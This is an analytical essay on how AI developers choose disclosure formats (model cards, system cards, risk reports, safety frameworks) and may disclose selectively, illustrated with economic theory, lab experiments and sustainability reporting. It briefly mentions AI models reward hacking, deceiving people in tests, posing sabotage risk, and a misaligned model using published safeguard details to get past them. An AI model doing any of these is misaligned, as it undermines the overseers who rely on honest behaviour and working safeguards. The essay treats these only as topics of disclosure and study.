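# Self-chosen transparency formats and strategic disclosure by AI developers

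## What developers publish and why the choice of document matters

Companies that build large AI models publish documents about how safe their models are. These may cover how often a model helps with dangerous requests, how good it is at finding flaws in software, whether it deceived people in tests, and what the company did in response. Customers, regulators, journalists and outside researchers depend on these documents because the developer runs most of the tests itself and often finishes them before anyone outside the company can use the model.

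Developers mostly decide what to publish, when, and in what form. Laws have begun to limit that freedom. But in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) found that neither California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what developers should disclose about models they use for their own research.

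An organisation's disclosure format is the kind of document, measure, standard and timing it uses to report on itself. Selective disclosure means publishing true, favourable information while withholding unfavourable information. A law against lying does not cover this, because what the company publishes is true. It is hard to tell from the documents alone whether AI developers choose their formats for this purpose. People have suspected the same of sustainability reports and published drug trials for longer, and in some of those cases investigators have obtained the withheld material.

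### The documents

A model card is a short developer-written summary of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. The computer scientist Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and many developers cite their paper as the template. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), lists the usual contents: basic information, intended uses, foreseeable but unintended uses, performance under different conditions and for different groups of people, a description of the training and test data, and ethical caveats. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, had some form of model card in January 2026.

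Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 cards from the same website. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, and usage information appeared under 97 of them. An earlier survey of about 32,000 cards, cited in *MetaGAI* (2026), found that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. This imbalance suits developers, but one would also expect it if they were just writing down the information they already had. An engineer can describe a model's architecture from memory, but can't describe a safety evaluation until someone has run it.

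A system card is a longer developer-written report on a released AI system, usually covering safety tests and safeguards. The name reflects the idea that a product often combines several models with filters, access rules and monitoring, so a card for one model does not describe the whole product. OpenAI made this argument to NTIA, adding that outsiders could reasonably expect information on such safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Opus 5 model is a typical recent example. It describes tests from before the release, including those that the company's own safety rules require. System cards have grown very long. The one for Claude Opus 4.8 runs to 244 pages, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the model arrived only six weeks after the previous one.

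Developers also write technical reports, which resemble research papers and focus on how they trained a model and what it can do. They choose how much of the training to describe. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method.

A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models and acting on dangerous results, so it can be complete without any test scores. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary. It names capability thresholds, such as a model being able to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. For each threshold, it lists the precautions the company plans for itself and the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry.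 Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

The newest of these documents is the risk report, a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. Unlike a system card, which can list results without drawing them together, a risk report requires the developer to reach an overall conclusion. Anthropic's version is supposed to connect capabilities, ways harm could come about, and precautions, then reach an overall level of risk and weigh it against the benefits. The company redacts some details, such as those about training methods and partner organisations, and aims to have outsiders review the reports. It has promised to publish them every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.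 The format grew out of a difficulty with thresholds. In its February report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) explained that ruling out one of its thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The last format, the blog post, has no customary contents, so a company can include a test result in one post and nobody will notice if the next leaves out that kind of result. Mamirov and colleagues found documentation scattered across white papers, code repositories, cards and posts, so a reader who can't find a number in one place cannot tell whether the developer withheld it or published it elsewhere.

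### Four places where a weakness can disappear

A developer can keep an unwelcome result from readers by choosing which document to publish, which measures to report, which products count as covered, or when to publish.

The choice of document matters because readers expect different things from each format. They don't expect a sabotage assessment in a two-page model card, for example. A developer can also disclose less in the same format from one release to the next. Meta's card for its LLaMA model listed the share of training data from each source, including 67% from one web collection and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, Meta said only that it used "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and no data from its own products. NTIA, which compared the two, concluded that such differences make it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

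Developers also choose which measures to include in a document. Mamirov and colleagues compared the material that five companies had published on their leading models in 2025 and found that the companies emphasised mostly different topics. xAI wrote mostly about refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk. Meta covered environmental footprint and community governance. OpenAI had the most extensive safety evaluations, with several outside organisations attacking the model, while Anthropic reported on reward hacking (gaming the training objective) and on the model's own welfare. These topics are all defensible, but because the five documents measure different things, a reader cannot use them to find out which model deceives people most often.

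Coverage is less visible, because it depends on definitions. Google attached a model card to its technical paper on PaLM 2 but, when NTIA wrote, had not released one for Bard, the chat service that ran on it. Models that a company uses internally are a larger gap. Charnock and colleagues say outsiders would need to know how capable these models are, what tasks they do, how long they work without a human steering them, and who has access. A developer that documents only its released products does not have to document any of this. One card can also cover two configurations of the same model, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does. The configuration for general use has extra safeguards, so a reader has to check which configuration a figure belongs to.

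Small differences in wording can change which models a developer's promise covers. In the changelog of its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic recorded that it had corrected a promise about later reports, changing "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" to "all future frontier models" to match the original commitment. On its policy page, the company described the same promise as covering frontier models "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5. A model that is somewhat better than Opus 4.5 but not at the frontier is covered by the first wording but not the other two, and the developer judges what counts as "frontier" and "clearly".

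Even a true and complete document is less useful if it comes late. A system card published a month after a product's release can't inform decisions made in the first week, and a risk report on a six-month cycle can leave a discovery unpublished for most of that time unless the rules provide for updates in between. (Anthropic revised its rules for such updates in May 2026.) In 2024 Anthropic admitted finishing a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, said the extra days had improved their quality, and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. That reasoning may well be right, but the change also means that evaluations which could produce bad news are due half as often.

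### Why silence should fail, and when it works

Economists have a strong argument that if readers treat silence as a bad sign, a company gains nothing by staying silent unless its results are the worst possible. The argument is called unraveling, and two papers from 1981 give its classic form. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or state a minimum, such as "at least six", but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer who hears nothing should expect an empty box.

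Suppose a company's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and readers pay a company whatever they believe its quality to be. If every company stays silent, readers assume the average quality, 3. Companies of quality 4 and 5 then do better by revealing their quality. Once they do, readers know that a silent company has quality 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so companies of quality 3 gain by disclosing too. The average among silent companies then falls to 1.5, so companies of quality 2 also disclose. Only companies of quality 1 stay silent, and readers can infer their quality from that silence.

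Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman facing a buyer. He explicitly assumed that communication costs nothing, that the salesman cannot misreport, and that the buyer can detect any withholding. In effect, the buyer can check even the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. Readers must also be as suspicious as the theory assumes, which experiments on real readers can test. If any of these conditions fails, some information can remain undisclosed.

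Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that even a fixed cost of disclosure can stop the unraveling partway. If revealing its quality costs a company 1 unit in the example above, the company with quality 5 nets 4 by disclosing, which is more than the 3 it would get by staying silent, so it discloses. The average quality of the silent companies is now 2.5, so the company with quality 4, which would net 3, discloses too. The average then falls to 2. The company with quality 3 would net exactly 2 by disclosing, so it has no reason to (a cost slightly above 1 would make it prefer silence), and the companies with qualities 1 and 2 would lose by disclosing. The bottom three therefore all stay silent, and a reader cannot tell the middling company from the worst.

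When quality varies continuously, companies disclose if their quality is above a threshold T that satisfies T − c = E[x | x ≤ T], where c is the cost of disclosing and the right-hand side is the average quality of companies below the threshold. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* derives this from the fact that a company exactly at the threshold must be equally well off disclosing or staying silent. If quality is uniform between 0 and 1, the average below T is T/2, so T = 2c. The lowest fifth of companies therefore stay silent at a cost of 0.1, and all of them do at a cost of 0.5.

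*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that disclosure costs do not always produce silence. Unraveling can still occur when the distribution of outcomes has a heavy lower tail, because silence then suggests something so bad that companies will accept the cost of disclosing to dispel it. The paper's data on managers' earnings forecasts also contain many negative surprises, which a model with one fixed cost would rule out. Smith adds that managers may volunteer bad news to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. The simple models thus predict more concealment than is found in financial markets, and similar reasons could explain why a company publishes an embarrassing safety result.

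The second failure fits AI testing better. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argued that managers hold back information that would move the share price but be of no use to competitors because investors do not know whether they have it. Since people with no evidence cannot prove that they have none, people with bad evidence can stay silent without revealing it.

Let quality again be uniform between 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that the sender holds evidence. Senders with evidence above some threshold t disclose it. Silence then has two sources:

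- senders with no evidence, who have probability 1 − p and average quality 1/2;
- senders with evidence below t, who have probability pt and average quality t/2.

The average quality behind silence is therefore [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]. A sender whose evidence shows exactly t must be indifferent between speaking and silence, so this average has to equal t. Rearranging gives

pt²/2 + (1 − p)t − (1 − p)/2 = 0.

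If readers think there is a 50% chance that a test exists (p = 0.5), the threshold t is about 0.41, so about two fifths of the senders who have evidence withhold it and look the same to readers as senders who never tested. At p = 0.9, the threshold drops to 0.24.

This is why it matters whether the existence of a test is public, even when the result is not. Once readers know that a developer has run the test, p is 1, silence no longer has an innocent explanation, and t falls to zero, so unraveling resumes. The equation has the solution t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)), so even when readers are 99% sure that the test took place, developers can still withhold the worst 9% of results. A rule that developers "usually" run a certain evaluation is a poor substitute for a dated public entry stating that this developer ran it on this model. Medical trial registries aim to provide that kind of entry.

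Knowing that a developer has some evidence is also less useful than knowing how much it has. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, Jiang (2019) considers a hedge fund that trades privately for an unknown period before it opens to investors. The manager can omit the early weeks and show only the recent ones, so however long the record is, investors can't rule out a longer one. In Jiang's equilibrium, some managers include poor early returns, but this doesn't change investors' beliefs. An AI developer that tests many successive versions of a model and publishes the later results is in a similar position. A few unflattering numbers in a system card are therefore weak evidence that the card is complete.

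### Picking the best of several measures

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N independent observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable. This does not fool the buyer, who knows N and assumes that every unreported observation is no better than the worst reported one. Milgrom mentioned but did not analyse the case in which N is uncertain and nobody can verify it, which is the usual case in safety testing.

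A company can overstate a model's safety by publishing only its best score, even if that score is genuine. Suppose the company can measure some property of the model in several equally valid ways, and each score equals the true mean plus an independent, normally distributed error. A score chosen in advance is right on average, but the best of 5 is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true mean, and the best of 10 is 1.54 above. If the true figure is 70 on a safety scale and the standard deviation is 5 points, a company that publishes the best of 5 scores will typically report about 76, and one that publishes the best of 10 will typically report about 78.

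Real safety tests overlap, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. When every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the best of 5 scores is still 0.82 standard deviations too high.

A reader who knows that the company picked the highest of 10 scores can subtract 1.54 standard deviations from it, which gives the true value on average. Without knowing the number of candidates, the reader can't make this correction, because a 78 that was the highest of 10 scores looks the same as a 78 that was the only score. Publishing more decimal places or a longer account of the chosen test does not help, because neither reveals how many candidates there were.

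The figure is also the same 1.16 whether or not the researcher intends to mislead. Someone who tries five versions of a test may sincerely believe that the one with the cleanest result is the one that "worked", and report only that one.

### When a gap counts as strategic

A suspicious gap in a published document is weak evidence of strategic disclosure, because an honest organisation could have produced the same document. Showing that the choice was strategic requires an independent record of what the organisation withheld, such as a regulator's file, a leaked memo or an outsider's test of the same product. Without that record, no one can tell whether the gap favours the organisation. The difference between the record and the published version must also favour the organisation, since otherwise the omission may be an editing error. Finally, other explanations must fit the facts less well.

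Four innocent explanations come up again and again in AI, and each leaves somewhat different traces.

Cost is the simplest explanation for gaps in what developers publish. Good documentation takes dedicated staff, and Charnock and colleagues note that complex tests of a model's skill at AI research are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. Cost can explain why a company never ran a test, but it explains much less well why a company that ran ten tests published only six, although checking results for sensitive material before release does take work. Gaps caused by cost should also fall on the expensive tests, regardless of how well the model did on them.

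The pace of releases may also explain gaps in documentation. Mamirov and colleagues remark that companies treat documentation as secondary to the product, which is easy to believe when new models come out six weeks apart. They add that engineers, safety staff and communications staff often work separately. Haste should leave gaps in both strong and weak results, and those gaps should be filled later. If a document presents strong results in polished form but still omits weak ones months later, haste is a poor explanation.

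Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold details of architecture, training data and the division of computing power between projects, but it rarely justifies withholding a failed safety test, from which a competitor would learn little about how to build the model. Charnock and colleagues also describe ways to disclose information while protecting trade secrets: publishing after a short delay, giving normalised figures instead of raw ones, or showing the details to auditors under a confidentiality agreement. If a company refuses all of these, trade secrecy is a less convincing reason for its silence.

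The security explanation deserves the most care, because a full description of a safeguard can help an attacker get past it or, as Charnock and colleagues point out, help a misaligned model do so. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers can publish general details of risks without undermining security, especially when other models have already shown the same risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for outside reviewers to work inside AI companies, would let the developer redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

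Another reason for reticence, according to Charnock and colleagues, is that admitting to light human oversight could attract public or regulatory scrutiny. Unlike the other four reasons, this is the motive that the three-part test is meant to detect.

Two of the cases above show how demanding the test is. Meta's vaguer account of the LLaMA 2 data fails at the first step because no outside record shows what the fuller account would have contained, and commercial secrecy explains the change at least as well as embarrassment does. Anthropic's insertion of the word "frontier" passes the first two steps, since both wordings are public and the narrower one favours the company. It fails at the third because the company's explanation, that it was restoring the wording of an earlier promise, is ordinary and anyone can check it against the earlier card. Neither result clears the developer, because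 successful concealment leaves no independent record. The test will therefore miss some real cases, especially where outsiders have the least access.

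## How readers respond to silence and to complicated reports

Unraveling works only if readers treat silence as a bad sign. Economists can test this in a laboratory because the software records what each participant knew and chose not to reveal.

### Silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had pairs of people play a simple game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, while senders earned more the higher the receiver guessed, whatever the true number was. A sender with a low number therefore had a reason to hide it, and a receiver who heard nothing should have guessed low.

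Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were right. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, so senders benefited from hiding low numbers.

But when players learned the true number right after every round, play moved towards the unraveling prediction. A receiver who guesses 5 after a silence and is then told that the number was 2 soon learns that silence usually means a low number. People who read company documents seldom get this kind of correction, because nobody tells them afterwards which results the company left out.

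### A true report that is hard to read

In *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), senders could not stay silent or lie, but they could choose how complicated to make the report. This makes it the closest laboratory test of whether people choose a format to hide bad news. Each sender had a secret number from 1 to 10 and picked a report length from 1 to 20. The computer then produced that many whole numbers, each between −10 and 10, which added up to the secret number. At length 1, the receiver saw the secret number itself. At length 5, a secret number of 2 might appear as 7, −4, 9, −10 and 0. Receivers had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, with no calculator or scratch paper, and the computer guessed at random for anyone who ran out of time.

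A sender lost 54 points if the receiver guessed 1 and earned 110 if the receiver guessed 10. The receiver earned 110 points for an exact guess, 102 for a guess off by one and 57 for one off by four. The 294 participants, mostly undergraduates, played 30 rounds and switched roles at random. After each round they learned the secret number, the length of the report and the guess.

If the unraveling argument held, only senders with a 1 would choose a long report. In practice, about 72% of senders with a 1 or 2 chose a length of 15 or more, and most of them chose the maximum of 20. Over 72% of senders with a 9 or 10 chose a length of 5 or less. Senders with a 5 were split, with 39% choosing a long report and 34% a short one.

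The long reports benefited senders with low numbers. With earnings measured from the lowest possible payoff, senders with a 2 earned 71% more than they would have if unraveling had worked, and senders with a 3 earned 16% more. Senders with a 10 earned 4% less. Receivers earned about 30% less than they would have with plain reports.

The receivers' median guess was correct for every secret number, but their average guess was 1.2 too high when the number was 1 and 0.9 too high when it was 2. When the report had 20 figures, the average secret number was 3.5 and the average guess was 4.1.

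These averages make receivers look more gullible than they were. About 10% of those who faced 20 figures ran out of time, and the computer replaced their answers with random guesses, which average 5.5. Excluding those guesses lowers the overestimate for these reports from 0.66 to 0.48. Receivers also couldn't guess below 1, so when the number was 1, every addition error produced an overestimate.

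To separate these effects from poor judgement, Jin and colleagues modelled a receiver who knows how senders behave and how often people add incorrectly. This receiver weighs both correctly, apart from an occasional random guess, but would still overestimate the numbers 1 to 3 by 0.71 on long reports. Real receivers overestimated them by 0.77, so most of the benefit to the worst senders came from the difficulty of the sums. Guesses about the numbers 4 to 7 are better evidence of misjudgement. The model receiver would guess 0.18 too low, because a long report is a sign of a low number, whereas real receivers guessed 0.10 too high.

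### Whether receivers knew

Receivers understood that senders tended to use long reports when the secret number was low. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked participants to estimate the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 figures. The average answer was 2.5, compared with a true average of 3.6 and an average of 4.2 for the same people's guesses during the game. Only 12.6% gave an estimate that was too high. Participants earned nothing for accuracy on this question, so some may have answered carelessly. As a group, though, they were more suspicious of long reports in general than they needed to be, but didn't apply that suspicion to the individual reports they saw during the game.

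The most likely reason is that they trusted their own arithmetic too much. In a paid test of four such sums, 34% of the 160 participants overestimated how many they got right. Adding this overconfidence to the model raised its predicted error for the middle numbers from −0.18 to 0.02, close to the actual 0.10. Adding the 12.6% of naive receivers instead raised it only to −0.15.

A rough calculation shows how overconfidence has this effect. The secret number was 7 in only about 5% of the reports with 15 or more figures. Suppose a receiver adds correctly 72.5% of the time, roughly the rate in the test, and is otherwise equally likely to be off by any amount up to nine in either direction. When the sum comes to 7, a receiver who is sure of it guesses 7, but the secret number is about 6 on average because some of those sums come from low numbers added up wrongly.

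Feedback helped receivers much less with long reports than with silence. Their average error on long reports fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten, and errors were about the same size in separate sessions without feedback. Senders, meanwhile, got better at the game. Those with a 10 cut their average report length from 5.8 to 2.5, and those with a 1 raised theirs from 14.5 to 16.0. Feedback may have helped less with long reports because receivers could dismiss a wrong sum as a slip and expect to do better next time, which they couldn't do when silence misled them.

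Jin and colleagues conclude that requiring simplicity can matter as much as requiring truth. This conclusion doesn't apply directly to safety documents. In the game, every figure after the first was padding, but a system card may be long because the developer ran many tests, and a limit on its length could give the developer a reason to drop some of them. Length alone is also a poor warning sign outside the laboratory. General Electric's annual filing for 2014 ran to 257 pages, slightly more than the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Aghamolla and Smith (2022) argue in *Strategic complexity in disclosure* that managers sometimes use complexity to obscure and sometimes to inform, and they find that complexity does not simply rise or fall with a company's performance.

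### One flattering number

A company can also mislead with a short, clear figure by choosing which one to report. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how buyers of AI cope with such partial information. The 330 participants, recruited online, made 30 decisions about whether a skin lesion looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems.

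Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Economists call the bad ones lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on markets where buyers can't judge quality. Every lemon had poor training data, but a third still scored well on accuracy. The pool changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and keep using it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw accuracy scores, and a group of 30 saw both accuracy and data quality. The experimenters decided who saw what, so the study does not show what sellers would choose to reveal. But participants who saw only accuracy were much like readers of a developer's report that gives a good benchmark score and omits the measure that would reveal the product's weakness.

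The first two columns of percentages below follow from the design. The last column is measured, and shows how much more people earned when they saw accuracy scores than when they saw only names. Each task paid up to 300 coins.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a high-scoring system is right | Gain from seeing accuracy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 coins |
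| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 coins |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 coins (not significant) |

Incomplete disclosure was therefore useful when most systems were good. But in the market with nine lemons, four systems had high scores and three of those were lemons. Even someone who followed the scores perfectly would do worse there than the 55% that the researchers expected of unaided people. Participants who saw both measures in that market earned 91 coins more per task than those who saw only names, so the omitted measure was worth far more than the published one.

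Accuracy scores changed which systems people chose, but had no significant effect on how often they delegated. With or without scores, they delegated about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% when there were six and 33% when there were nine. The 33% is far too high, since delegating was usually the worse choice when there were nine lemons. Participants overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Their estimates barely improved, although they learned after every decision whether it had been right.

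Even participants with full information, who could identify the one good system every time, delegated only 58% of their decisions to an AI, which lost them about 147 coins over the whole experiment. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may trust their own judgement too much, want to stay in control or distrust AI in general. A developer with a good product therefore can't be sure that full disclosure will win over its customers, which weakens one of the incentives that unraveling relies on.

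### Salad dressing before and after compulsory labels

Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used nutrition labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after a US law required labels on most foods. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat salad dressing had one and most higher-fat dressings did not.

Before the law required nutrition labels on salad dressings, shoppers could infer from a missing label that a dressing was not low-fat. They could infer little else, because fat content varied widely among the unlabelled dressings. Mathios found that sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly once labels became mandatory.

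This case does well on the three-part test. The compulsory labels independently record what the makers had left out, and the omission had favoured the makers. Cost is a weak explanation for the omission, since printing a label costs about the same whatever the fat content. Buyers' indifference to fat is also a weak explanation, because sales of the rich dressings fell once the labels were compulsory. The evidence covers a whole group of products, so it cannot establish why any particular company left off its label.

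The fall in sales does not by itself show that shoppers were naive. A careful shopper who knew only that unlabelled dressings were fattier than labelled ones would have assumed each had the group's average fat content, and would also have stopped buying the fattest ones once labels showed how fatty they were. But labelling was cheap, so makers of the leaner unlabelled dressings should have labelled theirs to stand out. Many did not, which suggests they expected shoppers to pay little attention to a missing label.

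A labelling rule may work even if shoppers still pay little attention to labels. Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff note in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* that compulsory labels may at first change what manufacturers produce more than what shoppers buy.

### Would experts do better?

Regulators, professional evaluators and large customers have clear advantages over the people in these experiments. They have more than 60 seconds, and they read many similar documents, so they may notice that a usual test is missing. They can question the developer, and some regulators can require answers. They can also use software to search and summarise a long report, much as a calculator would have solved the adding problem, but software can't recover a result that the developer left out.

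None of the experiments above tested readers like these, and the evidence from elsewhere is indirect. High stakes alone do not seem to prevent poor choices. Jin and colleagues cite a study of 23,894 employees at a US firm who chose health insurance with their own money. Most picked a plan that was worse than another available plan no matter what happened to their health, and the extra spending came to 24% of their premiums. But these were ordinary employees, not insurance specialists.

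According to Erlei and colleagues, endoscopists in one experiment combined AI advice with their own judgement rationally, while radiologists in another made better decisions when the AI's signal was certain but failed to adjust properly when it was uncertain. In both cases someone had already verified the quality of the system. The doctors had to decide how far to trust a particular prediction, which is easier than working out what a supplier has left out.

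Experts may also choose not to read a document they could understand. In *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, Qu, Williams and colleagues (2024) studied a game that rewards players for matching one another's choices. Sophisticated players became less likely to analyse an extra disclosure, especially if they thought others wouldn't understand it. Investors can face this incentive, because a share price depends partly on what other investors believe. Regulators face it much less, because their job is to find out whether the product is safe.

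Complicated disclosures may pose a different problem for outside evaluators. Jin and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Eduardo Perez-Richet and Delphine Prady in which a certifier, such as a bond-rating agency, has to work through a seller's disclosures before giving approval. In the model, even good sellers may make their disclosures more complicated because this can lead the certifier to lower its standard.

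## Sustainability reports and the choice of a reporting standard

The US nutrition law required the same label format for every salad dressing. Companies have had far more choice in how they report on their environmental and social record, because several organisations publish competing standards, and most countries long let them follow one, several or none. Readers still expect a report. Nearly all of the 100 largest companies in Japan, France and the United Kingdom publish sustainability reports, according to *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016).

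### The standards on offer

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), a non-profit organisation, writes the broadest standards. They serve employees, local communities and campaigners as well as investors, so they mainly cover a company's effects on the world. A company can claim to report "in accordance with" the GRI standards or "with reference to" them. The first claim is stricter, but the company still decides which topics involve its most significant impacts. It must cover all of those topics and give a reason for leaving out any required item. GRI accepts four reasons: the item does not apply, the law forbids disclosure, the information is confidential, or the company doesn't have it. A company that makes the second claim can choose which disclosures to report, as long as it publishes an index of them. Someone who sees only the GRI name on a report's cover can't tell which claim the company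 made.

In 2018, the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) published separate standards for 77 industries, each listing a few topics likely to affect a company's finances and therefore matter to investors, its intended readers. A bank reports on different topics from a coal mine, but reports from two coal mines should be comparable. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which belongs to the foundation behind the accounting rules used in most of the world, took over these standards in 2022. Companies that follow the ISSB's general standard have to consider the SASB topics for their industry, but may conclude that some don't apply to them.

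The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), set up by an international body of financial regulators, covered only climate, and asked companies mostly about what climate change might cost them rather than about their own effect on the climate. Its 2017 recommendations consist of 11 disclosures under four themes: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets (*Understanding climate-related disclosures of UK financial institutions*, a Bank of England paper). Companies could declare their support for the recommendations without anyone checking what they then published. The task force disbanded in 2023, and the ISSB built its climate standard on the recommendations.

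CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, sends companies a questionnaire on behalf of investors and large customers and scores the answers. The questionnaire is more than 100 pages long, according to Hejrani's University of Auckland doctoral paper, *Climate Reporting Based on Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) Framework*. If a company chooses to keep its answers non-public, only investors who have signed up to CDP can read them.

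These differences let a company hide a weakness without breaking any standard's rules. A chemical company that pollutes rivers but emits little carbon could follow the TCFD recommendations in full and never mention the rivers. To show that it chose the TCFD to avoid mentioning them, an investigator would need to know what its GRI report would have contained. The closest record is companies' non-public answers to CDP, which they shared with investors but not the public. None of the studies below uses these answers that way, so the evidence covers what companies disclosed within a standard or across all their reports, not why they chose one standard over another.

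### Whether the worst polluters hide the most

*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), by Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, found that companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed. The study covered 4,750 listed companies with headquarters in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007. Its finding contradicts what *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) describes as the prevailing view, that poor environmental performers publicise good news and conceal bad news.

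They bought their data from Trucost, a firm that estimates companies' environmental impact. Trucost divided each company's revenue among 464 industries and used national pollution registers to estimate how much of each pollutant a company with that mix of business would release and what resources it would use. It then put a price on the harm, such as $31 for a ton of greenhouse gas. It also recorded which of these quantities each company had published as worldwide figures, in any of its reports or on its website.

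Marquis and colleagues defined selective disclosure as the difference between two shares:

selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators published − share of estimated damage that those indicators account for.

Their example is a railway with 27 relevant indicators that publishes 22 of them, or 81%. If those 22 account for only 51% of its environmental damage, it scores 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. The railway looks open, but the five indicators it omits account for nearly half the damage. A steelmaker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions would get a negative score, because that one indicator covers most of its damage. A company scores zero if it publishes everything or nothing.

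In an earlier draft of the paper, Marquis and Toffel reported an average score of −0.10, so the average company was not using trivial figures to obscure its worst ones. Some companies, however, scored as high as 0.63. A company one standard deviation more damaging than another scored about 0.10 lower, nearly half the standard deviation of the scores.

Marquis and Toffel attribute this to scrutiny. Regulators, journalists and campaigners watch heavy polluters closely, so a polluter that publishes a misleading selection is more likely to be caught. Differences between countries fit this explanation. Having more environmental groups per head or stronger civil liberties made no difference to companies overall, but each made the most damaging companies less selective. Companies with shares listed on a foreign stock exchange were also less selective, scoring −0.106 on average against −0.051 for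 the rest, possibly because their managers had become used to stricter disclosure rules.

The way the score is calculated may explain part of the result. Two companies might each have 20 relevant indicators and publish only their greenhouse gas emissions, the figure that investors ask for most. If those emissions make up 80% of the first company's damage and 30% of the second's, the first scores 0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75 and the second scores 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25. The first company looks much less selective, although both made the same choice. Marquis and Toffel compared companies within broad industries, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also found that leaving out companies that disclosed nothing changed the result little.

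The study fails the first step of the three-part test. Trucost's figures are independent, but they estimate what a typical company in the same lines of business would emit, so they can't show what any particular company knew and withheld. For the same reason, a company counted as "damaging" is one in a dirty business, and it may be cleaner than its direct rivals. Marquis and Toffel acknowledge that they could not observe motives and that some selective disclosure may be inadvertent.

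The finding still weakens the simple suspicion, because a company's incentive to hide something depends on both how bad it is and how likely the company is to be caught. A moderately polluting company that nobody watches may publish a more misleading report than an oil company. If the same holds for AI, a little-known developer's documents may deserve more suspicion than those of a leading developer whose every release attracts outside testers.

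### What companies wrote after endorsing the TCFD

Companies that endorsed the TCFD led investors to expect a particular kind of disclosure, so researchers could check whether the companies' reports changed afterwards. In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), Bingler, Kraus and Leippold trained a language model called ClimateBERT to find passages about climate risk and sort them into the TCFD's four themes. Its training data included more than 17,000 hand-labelled sentences from company reports. They applied the model to the annual reports of more than 800 companies that supported the TCFD, covering six years and starting before the TCFD published its recommendations.

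Between 2017 and 2020, the amount of climate disclosure rose by only about 1.9 percentage points. Most of the increase was in governance and risk management, where a company can describe its committees and procedures. Outside energy and utilities, companies wrote particularly little about strategy or about metrics and targets, which investors need in order to judge how exposed a company is. Bingler and colleagues concluded that support for the TCFD was mostly cheap talk and that companies had cherry-picked the least revealing themes. They suspect many companies had just rearranged information they were already publishing.

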